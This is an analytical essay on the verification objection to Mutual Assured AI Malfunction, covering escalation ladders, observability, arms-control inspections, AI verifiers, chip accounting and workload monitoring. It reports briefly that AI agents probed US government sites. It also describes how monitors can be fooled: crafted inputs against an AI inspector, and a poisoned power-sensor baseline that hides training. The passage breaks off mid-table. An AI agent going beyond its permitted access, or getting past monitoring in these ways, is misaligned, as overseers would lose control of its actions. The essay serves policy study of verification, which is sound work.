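# The verification objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

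## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose, and what must rivals be able to see?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a deterrence scheme in which a state that tries to gain dominance through advanced artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. MAIM is one part of their plan for national security. The other parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and building up a country's own chip supply and AI industry.

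The verification objection is that MAIM cannot produce the stability it is meant to, because a state that holds back from the AI race cannot prove it. Proof would require inspections, which rival states would refuse, so each side would keep suspecting the other and be somewhat tempted to strike early. Several writers who responded to the MAIM paper make parts of this argument, but none makes all of it.

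### From superintelligence to sabotage

In the paper, superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than "artificial general intelligence", a looser term that often means AI able to do the intellectual work of a typical person. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Hendrycks said such a system would be far better than the world's experts at, for example, weapons research, AI research and running a business.

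The argument, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents it, begins with a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control of it. If the state keeps control, it can threaten its rivals, perhaps by designing a missile defense that makes their nuclear weapons useless or by finding a way to track the submarines that carry them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize pace more than any one weapon, because a state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone could answer them. They write that an American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including its own allies.

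Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act before it succeeds. A government that foresees this has much less reason to start, since it would spend a fortune on something its rivals would then disable. So it chooses restraint, which means not pursuing superintelligence to gain a decisive lead. It can still build and use a great deal of ordinary AI. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a regime in which a state limits AI development at home and uses the threat of sabotage to make its rival do the same. The domestic limits get less attention than the sabotage, but they are the part a state would have to prove.

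How likely is the chain to hold? Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to put numbers on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that feels threatened, and splits the argument into three premises:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
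- Given that expectation, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 25 percent chance that the dynamic works as described. They are one analyst's guesses, and the premises are not independent, as Delaney notes, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully. Still, the exercise shows how much the paper's argument depends on one government being alarmed enough to attack and the other being cautious enough to yield.

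### Intelligence recursion and the escalation ladder

A lead of a few months in AI would not normally justify attacking another great power. Peter Wildeford and Delaney objected to MAIM on similar grounds, arguing that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so it is unclear that either could pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by pointing to what the original paper calls an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs together design the next generation of AI. At present, human researchers do this work with AI assistance.

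Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace, then copies it 10,000 times. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, around the clock. The actual gain would be far smaller because experiments take time and computing power is scarce, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. A small lead at the start of the recursion could then become a very large one by the end. Human oversight would also be thin while the recursion ran, so the developer would risk losing control.

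Intelligence recursion is therefore the paper's main example of a red line, an activity that a state declares it will respond to. Delaney calls even this line fuzzy, because research can be automated gradually.

The response itself comes in stages, which the paper arranges as an escalation ladder. In general terms, the rungs are:

1. espionage, to learn what a rival's AI projects are doing;
2. covert sabotage, which degrades a project without announcing itself;
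3. overt cyberattacks, which disrupt it visibly;
4. physical strikes on datacenters;
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike. They do not advocate such attacks, and in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" because lesser measures would be enough.

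The lower rungs serve partly as warnings. If a state ignores early interference, its rival can step up the pressure to show it is serious, well before anyone considers missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think this gives the racing state repeated chances to stop. They also think the attacks would work, because frontier AI depends on enormous datacenters that are hard to bury, a fragile chip supply chain, and companies with lax security.

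In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that sabotage can both work reliably and stay confined to AI. Cyberattacks should get harder once developers seriously defend themselves, and a delay of a few months may not achieve much. A missile attack on many datacenters would probably start a full-scale war. This is a serious problem for the middle of the escalation ladder, where MAIM most needs options that are both effective and limited.

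### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. The resemblance is loose. Hendrycks told Frazier that the acronym is mostly meant to allude to MAD, and that the situation does not repeat nuclear history.

Under MAIM, rivals threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds. They act when they judge that the project has become an imminent danger, even if no one has attacked first. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) relies instead on retaliation. A state may be able to launch a successful first strike, but it will suffer terribly afterward.

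Because of that difference, some criticisms of MAIM don't apply. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They seem right on this narrow point, since a government that expects to lose its project will hesitate to start it, whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

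The difference also creates a weakness, which Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute identified. If the worst that happens to a racing state is the loss of its AI program, then it ends up about as badly off by racing and failing as by giving up the program voluntarily, so it has little reason not to try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on defenses, which would slow it down, and that ignoring every warning would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes deterrence depend largely on the threat of escalation beyond sabotage.

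The most important difference between MAD and MAIM for verification is what triggers an attack. MAD's trigger is a nuclear strike, a discrete event that no government could overlook, while MAIM's is a judgment about how far a rival's research program has come and where it is heading. MAIM therefore requires rivals to know what is going on inside each other's laboratories, whereas MAD could work even if they knew little about them, provided that each side's weapons would survive a first strike.

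### A default that needs upkeep

The paper makes two claims about MAIM that readers have often treated as one. Delaney calls them descriptive and normative, and Mowshowitz draws the same distinction.

The first claim is that MAIM is already the default, because large AI projects are visible and vulnerable, several states could disrupt them, and one alarmed rival is enough to do so. On this view, states can deter each other without negotiating a lengthy treaty, as long as they recognize the position they are in.

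Mowshowitz argues that for MAIM to work, every major power would have to believe that at least one other power takes superintelligence seriously, that this power would escalate to stop a bid for it, and that the escalation would either succeed or end in total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons on the correct bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz also questions whether rivals could reliably identify an attempt at superintelligence. Developers were making little effort to hide their work when the MAIM paper came out, but they could start hiding it.

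Hendrycks's remarks also weaken the claim that MAIM already describes the strategic situation. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, about two weeks after the paper was published, Hendrycks said that the account described where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet thinking in these terms. The claim that MAIM is the default is easier to defend as a forecast that once leaders believe superintelligence is near, they will start to threaten each other's projects, whether or not anyone has planned a regime.

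The second claim is that this default is crude and dangerous, and that states should make it more stable. They should spell out their escalation ladders, so that a rival does not mistake a limited act for the start of a war. They should build datacenters in remote places to keep civilians out of harm's way, the same reason nuclear planners came to prefer military targets over cities. They should avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing for a breakout. They should also let each other see more of these projects. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War adversaries allowed observation flights over their territory, as an example of states giving up some secrecy for the sake of stability.

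The main tools for maintaining MAIM are espionage, sabotage, verification and a joint off-switch, which the parties set up by agreement to shut projects down. Hendrycks and colleagues sort these tools by whether they gather information or stop a project, and by whether a state can use them alone.

| | For information | For action |
|---|---|---|
| A state acting alone | Espionage | Sabotage |
| Rivals acting by agreement | Verification | Joint off-switch |

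Verification here means checking compliance by agreed methods, such as inspections or monitoring devices. Spying may reveal the same facts, but the other side has not agreed to it and has good reason to obstruct it.

The top row of the table is enough for the default regime, while the bottom row applies to the more stable version. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see the regime as a way to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement whose stability they can verify. Delaney goes further, arguing that lasting stability depends "crucially on verification" because, without confidence that rivals are complying, each side feels pressure to defect first. The objection therefore has force if states get stuck in the top row, even if MAIM can arise.

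### Racing and restraint must look different

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for managing advanced AI, says that for a regime of this kind to be stable, each side needs enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. The survey's outlook is fairly hopeful because states could deliberately increase both.

Rivals need visibility for two reasons, however. The more obvious is to detect racing while there is still time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja believe there would be time, because most projections put months to years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. If the gap were only days, even a rival that was watching closely could be too late to act.

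Rivals must also be able to see when a state is holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that only runs consumer services. They hope that AI-assisted inspections will eventually help. But a state that is not racing may own the same chips and employ the same kinds of researchers as one that is, and satellite images can't show that it has no secret project.

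Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes a state can make when observability is poor, meaning that it cannot clearly see what a rival's AI projects are doing. It may miss a real bid for superintelligence and lose its chance to stop it (a false negative), or see a bid where there is none (a false positive). In Arnold's example of a false positive, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, so Washington sets its sabotage plans in motion.

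False positives do harm even before any attack, because a government that expects them has less reason to hold back. Suppose a government thinks it has a 70 percent chance of suffering a maiming attack if it races to build superintelligence. If rivals can recognize restraint, holding back might lower that chance to 5 percent, which gives the government a strong reason to do so. If rivals cannot tell the difference and act on suspicion, holding back might lower it only to 60 percent, and the government would be giving up superintelligence to reduce its risk by ten percentage points.

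## Why can a state not simply show that it is not racing?

Assembled from the points that different critics make, the verification objection runs like this:

1. Rivals cannot reliably tell from outside that a state is holding back.
2. To prove it, the state would have to open its laboratories and datacenters to intrusive inspection, which governments will refuse.
3. Suspicion therefore persists, even when both sides are holding back.
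4. Lasting suspicion puts each side under pressure to strike early.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers, makes the fullest argument that rivals cannot see enough of each other's work. Wildeford and Delaney agree, as does David Abecassis in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Abecassis also comes closest to the objection about inspections, arguing that MAIM's way of gaining access is circular. There is near agreement that suspicion would persist. Delaney expects it wherever states lack confidence in each other's compliance, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that without verification each side would fear the other's secret work. Arnold also argues that states would face pressure to strike early.

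The verification objection depends on its first claim, that satellites and spies cannot show that a rival is holding back. If they could, nobody would need to ask for inspections.

### Why a promise settles nothing

If a government announces that it is not pursuing superintelligence, a rival cannot tell from the announcement whether this is true. A government pursuing it in secret would announce the same thing to avoid sabotage.

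Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China has a secret project. Beijing would deny it either way, so a denial leaves the figure at 40 percent. To lower it, Washington needs evidence that would probably look different if the project existed, so it sends spies to search, and they find nothing. If they would have caught a real project half the time, the chance falls to 25 percent. If they would have caught it nine times in ten, it falls to about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general, a search that finds nothing lowers suspicion more when the searcher is better at finding projects. The suspected state has few ways to improve the searcher's ability short of letting the searchers in.

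Showing that no project exists is also much harder than finding one. An intelligence service can confirm a project by locating a single secret datacenter, but to rule one out it must account for every place where one could be. Wildeford and Delaney say a state might conceal its work by building datacenters underground or by spreading training across many locations. Rivals can worry that a state has done these things even if it has done neither.

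### What satellites and spies would miss

Arnold reads the MAIM paper as recommending that states mainly monitor computing power, chips and datacenters, which are comparatively easy to count. He doubts that these are good measures of progress, because better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much, and satellite photographs can't show any of them.

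Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American frontier models required, partly through advances in algorithm design. The model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had not warned them. The example shows that analysts who count chips can badly misjudge a lab. It is weaker evidence that a state could reach superintelligence on a small budget, since R1 caught up with American models but did not surpass them.

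The problem could grow with time, however. A reader commenting on Delaney's review of the MAIM debate calculated that if algorithms keep becoming about three times more efficient each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars now will cost about $4 million in five years. By then frontier models will be more capable, and rivals may not care about a model that cheap. But they will care if a fixed level of capability is enough to automate AI research, because each year smaller projects, which are easier to hide, would be able to reach it.

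Good indicators are also of little use if analysts can't read them in time. Arnold worries about a "fast takeoff", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Such speed would make it harder for a state to prove its restraint, because the evidence would soon be out of date. If a country could move from ordinary AI to a decisive lead within weeks, evidence that it was holding back in March would do little to reassure its rivals in April.

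Restraint is also harder to show when there are many sites to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, plus several in allied European countries, and some of them have many worksites. With more sites, foreign analysts are more likely to miss something and more likely to misread innocent activity. If a restrained country has 20 AI sites, each with an independent 5 percent chance of looking suspicious to those analysts, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is about 64 percent.

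Arnold thinks China can monitor Western labs more easily than Western states can monitor Chinese ones, because security at Western labs is lax and open societies are easier to spy on, while Chinese firms have close ties to a government that watches its own population closely. The secrecy that protects Chinese labs would also make Chinese restraint harder to believe. The leading Chinese firms offset this a little by releasing open models, but these show what a lab has finished and reveal little about its current work.

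Espionage could fill some of these gaps, but some botched spying missions during the Cold War nearly led to dangerous escalation, even though Washington and Moscow tacitly tolerated some spying. A spy who gets close enough to measure a rival's AI progress may also be close enough to steal the methods behind it, so the target has reason to treat any spy as a thief. Arnold adds that states may spread disinformation to make their programs look less advanced than they are. Because a racing state would do this to escape sabotage, a state that really is behind will find it hard to convince anyone.

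### A red line that runs through ordinary AI

Most of Arnold's worries are about facts a rival can't see, but Abecassis raises a problem that would remain even if the rival could see everything.

A company that wants to sell a better programming assistant trains a model to write and debug code. Those skills are also useful for AI research, so the model probably moves its developer closer to an intelligence recursion, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers can't predict how much closer, since they have not been able to forecast how well their next model will do at even a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities.

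Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run ends. They can use post-training, which is further training for particular skills or behavior, and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Abecassis notes that even a model's developers cannot entirely foresee these gains. An evaluation that finds a model harmless may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model can do months later.

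Progress of this kind comes in small steps. Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney all compare it to "salami slicing", in which a state takes what it wants in steps too small to justify a response. The usual worry is that a racing state will exploit this deliberately, but a state acting in good faith can also drift close to the threshold for a response just by building useful products. Even a rival that could read all of the state's code would have to guess what the state planned to do next. This makes the problem harder than secrecy, because better surveillance would not solve it.

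Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Outsiders can monitor both far more easily than they can monitor research methods. Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. Comparing the possible lines shows that the easier a line is to observe, the more it delays those benefits.

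| Where the line falls | What a rival must be able to see | What else the line rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | How a lab does its daily work | Very little |
| Models capable of such research | Test results, during and after training | Probably the best coding models |
| Large concentrations of computing power | Big datacenters and their power supply | Most frontier AI, whatever its purpose |
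| Advanced chip fabrication | A small number of specialized plants | Growth in most advanced AI, and other uses of the chips |

A state can therefore show some forms of restraint. If it has no large datacenters, its rivals can largely confirm that with overhead imagery. But it can't easily show the restraint that MAIM requires, in which it keeps its datacenters and ordinary AI but does not race.

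### Large datacenters, slow recursions and useful vagueness

MAIM's defenders reply that frontier AI is hard to hide for now. Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to work because datacenters are huge and security is lax, and these conditions also make spying easier. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot a giant project in the desert.

Large datacenters are visible to satellites, which is a good answer to the fear that a state could build superintelligence in a basement. But satellite images don't show whether a datacenter is serving customers or automating research. Spies who can read a lab's internal messages may learn that nothing alarming is going on, so poor security helps a state prove restraint, though only until the labs improve their defenses.

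In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of the paper accepts that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thinks the limited visibility causes little trouble while security is terrible and frontier datacenters are few, but that states "eventually will need" to address it actively. Visibility would then depend on agreements between states, which might include keeping computing power centralized or disclosing how much each state has, where it is and what it is used for.

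In reply to the concern about speed, Hendrycks and Khoja say they expect a recursion to take months to years. If it turned out to be too fast, they say, states could use MAIM's transparency measures to support earlier red lines. Their expectation is reasonable, though it depends on forecasts of something that has never happened. Their fallback assumes that the transparency measures already exist.

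Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws likewise constrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney similarly notes that NATO has no exact rule for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

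These examples show that a vague threat can discourage an aggressor. They are less help to a state that wants to prove its innocence, because it can't show that it has stayed within a limit nobody has defined. The power grid comparison also understates the difficulty, since everyone notices a blackout. Courts hear evidence and settle disputes about what is "reasonable", whereas rival states would be judging each other. Hendrycks and Khoja do want continuing talks to clarify the limits, and they reject thresholds as vague as "AGI". Talks would help a restrained state learn what its rivals fear, but it would still need evidence to reassure them.

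The broadest reply from MAIM's proponents is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair response to anyone who blames MAIM for the danger, but it does not show that MAIM can remove it.

### Two cases from 2026

Two episodes at American companies give some idea of how much outsiders can learn when nobody is trying especially hard to deceive them.

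In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress from AI. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The statements are compatible. The News International describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is the AI-assisted research that Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from fully autonomous recursion. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had used "recursive self-improvement" in the stricter sense in August. Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported Sekhon's view that it was the core investment case for the industry's spending, but that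 current technology was far from achieving it.

An analyst in Beijing would have had to work out which sense each executive meant. Release dates and test scores are public, but a lab can release better models faster because it has more chips, is better organized, or has AI doing more of the research. Only DeepMind has the internal figures that would help tell these explanations apart.

The OpenAI case is closer to a test of restraint, because the company stopped some of its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) places the decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents involving its AI agents. The two accounts therefore differ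 even on when the pause began.

A foreign government would have had difficulty confirming OpenAI's account from outside the company. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public programming interface kept running normally (Beijing Business Today, 2026), so customers would have noticed nothing. A rival with detailed data on the power use of a particular training site might have seen a dip, but maintenance could also cause one. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal systems could have learned much more, but the public had only the company's statement to rely on.

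Confirming OpenAI's pause would also not have shown that the United States was holding back. OpenAI paused for its own safety reasons, and this did not bind other American labs. That same week, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China.

Eleven days is admittedly a harsh test, because a halt of several years would leave more traces, such as idle construction sites, canceled chip orders and researchers looking for other jobs. A state could still move its best people and chips to a secret project, but it would have much more to hide.

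OpenAI has since proposed thresholds at which every lab would have to show that its safeguards work before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the site ai-today.org. To help establish a common measure of progress, the company published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Rivals could use such figures to follow the models that a lab reports, but they would need access to the lab to know that it had reported all of them.

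## Would rivals accept the inspections that could settle the doubt?

Letting rivals inspect AI laboratories would answer many questions that satellites and spies leave open, but the verification objection assumes that governments will refuse. Political scientists have explained why a government might refuse even if it is keeping its promises, and engineers are trying to design inspections that reveal less.

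### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive for everyone in them, yet agreements to stop them are rare. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by giving its rival enough access to check. But an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

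Coe and Vaynman model a deal between a state that might arm and a rival that monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum for the chance of detection. It must also not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose deterring cheating takes an 80 percent chance of detection, but access that gives more than a 60 percent chance would leave the inspected state too exposed. Then no level of access works, even if both sides would be better off with a deal.

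In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A technology that hid everything else from inspectors could therefore, in principle, remove the obstacle. The minimum still matters in practice. It rises when cheating could succeed quickly and bring a large advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect of superintelligence.

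Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's example of a state that resisted inspection without having the weapons its rivals suspected. By 1996 it had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 war. American suspicion had some basis, though, because Iraq planned to resume the programs once sanctions ended.

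Inspections are easier to accept when they can be narrow. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish two types of Soviet missile that looked identical from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. They measured neutrons from the warheads, which caused little disruption to the base. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which recounts the case, finds no comparable measurement that could reveal a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

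### AI in the "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and are so intertwined that a rival can't inspect one without seeing the other. Software that manages a retailer's deliveries, for example, could also manage an army's supplies. Inspectors might need to see such a system's algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it to check limits on it.

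Nuclear inspections reveal less than AI inspections would. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns about reactors but very little about the country's tanks, ships or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections, and why an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for general-purpose AI models.

Vaynman and Volpe's chapter is about arms control in general rather than MAIM. They assume that other companies and governments will be able to see AI breakthroughs fairly easily, and that no country's lead will last long enough to reshape the international order. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a recursion could produce such a lead. If they are right, agreement is less likely than the chapter suggests, because Vaynman and Volpe say that states would have too much reason to cheat if the first to succeed gained a massive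 advantage.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, perhaps by running it on distinct hardware. This could help with AI weapons, but it would do less for MAIM, because a commercial lab could begin an intelligence recursion without any military system.

### Can the threat of sabotage win access?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections from rivals that would otherwise refuse. A state that refuses risks losing datacenters that only serve customers, so it has a reason to allow inspections.

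Abecassis, in MIRI's critique, argues that using threats to win inspections is circular. The threatening state must be able to monitor the red line it sets, but monitoring it requires the access the state is trying to win. The state could instead threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. Abecassis says this seems unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any transparency gained through coercion would need close scrutiny.

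Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with spying and threats of sabotage and then "mature into a system of international verification". The danger of this early arrangement would give both sides a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise be in no hurry to accept.

This does break the circle logically, because a government can make a threat without proof that its rival has crossed a red line. If American satellites spotted a huge new datacenter in China, Washington could say that it would assume the worst until it learned what the building was for. Washington could make this crude threat on rough evidence, and might get slightly better evidence in return.

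But the transparency-security trade-off remains, and the threat may make it worse. A threat raises the consequences of refusal, but it doesn't make inspection safer. A state that expects sabotage has particular reason to worry that inspectors will notice details such as where the cooling equipment is or which cables matter most. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors can collect targeting information for limited strikes. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it faced sanctions and air strikes.

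MAIM's proponents could reply that states are supposed to leave their AI projects open to sabotage anyway. That is a fair reply to concerns about sabotage, but inspectors might also steal algorithms or trained models, which would help their own country pull ahead.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would read a facility's code and commands on site, then report only whether the facility was complying with agreed limits. Human inspectors could not do this as safely, because they might pick up secrets by accident and pass them on. They call the idea of AI inspection "speculative but increasingly plausible".

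*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an arrangement could work in general. The parties agree on a model, the question it will answer, the information it will receive and the answers it may give. The model runs in isolation and keeps no memory of the session. In the paper's simplest example, two people find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth, because the model can only output "first" or "second". For MAIM, the question might be whether a lab has fully automated its research, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers. One answer reveals very little, but a long series of questions could reveal much more.

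The guarantees would be weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs. A model can misread code, especially code written to deceive it. Shumailov and colleagues also note that if everyone can examine the model, anyone with a copy can search in private for inputs that fool it. If Chinese engineers could study the verifier closely enough to rule out an American backdoor, they could also practice deceiving it.

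As a proof of concept, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that outside software cannot read or change. The hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the program together with a random number the other party has just chosen, which confirms that the agreed program is running and that the signature is new. In tests such as answering questions about private documents, the system leaked almost none of the sensitive details. Judging whether an AI lab is racing would be much harder than these tasks.

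Rivals may not trust a verifier that the other side could have altered. A valid signature shows that nobody has swapped the program, but the program may have contained a backdoor from the start. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and they set aside side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's timing. In a dispute between the United States and China, neither would have much reason to rely on the other's chips.

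Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to get around this. Building on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, they designed a device for the cables that connect a datacenter to the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The device computes hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
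2. The inspecting state receives the hashes but not the data. The owner can check this, because an optical splitter sends the owner a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors.
3. The inspecting state later picks some hashes, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check them without showing them to the inspectors.

If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the falsification. The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, but the secure facility still needs trustworthy computers, so the design reduces the problem without eliminating it. The device is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

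### Counting chips and watching them work

Much of the research on verification focuses on hardware, which is easier to check than what a piece of code is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a detailed technical survey by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state uses its declared computing power as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared supply. The survey describes six sources of evidence: security features in chips, taps on networks, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. States could start using the human sources fairly soon, but can't be sure how well they would work. The technical sources could be more precise, but cheaters will probably be able to get around them until engineers improve them substantially.

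**Chip accounting** is most promising for new chips, because only a few companies make the essential parts and inspectors could track each chip from the factory. Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably find datacenters that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million hidden chips could fill 100 sites of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous projects come to need fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of verification.

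**Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and not invasive. Engineers have built a rough prototype for one of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Smugglers could still divert chips before anyone installs them, or use very fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is.

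**On-site inspection** is the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as ready to use, but cites a judgment that audits able to detect active deception are not yet feasible. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged case of such deception, from a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers to try to deceive inspectors. Inspectors can guard against this by testing whether the machines run.

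**Workload monitoring** checks what chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip. A detector trained on permitted work, which was either idling or running a finished model for users, flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of forbidden training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

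The weak point was the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the data that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. An owner who knew when inspectors were recording could try to do the same. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the detector against an owner who keeps adjusting to it.

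MAIM adds another difficulty, because AI systems that do research are, much of the time, already trained models being run, and a current sensor might not distinguish them from a customer service system. An intelligence recursion also involves training new models, which the sensor might detect, but states that want to keep ordinary AI will also want to permit some training.

| Method | What it can show | What it gives away | What it misses | State of development |
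|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verifier | Whether declared code passes an agreed test | In principle, only the verdict | Code kept elsewhere or written to fool it | Proof of concept on simpler tasks |
| Chip accounting | How many chips a state has and who holds them | The scale of its computing power | Smuggled or untraced chips, and how the owner uses them | Partly possible now |
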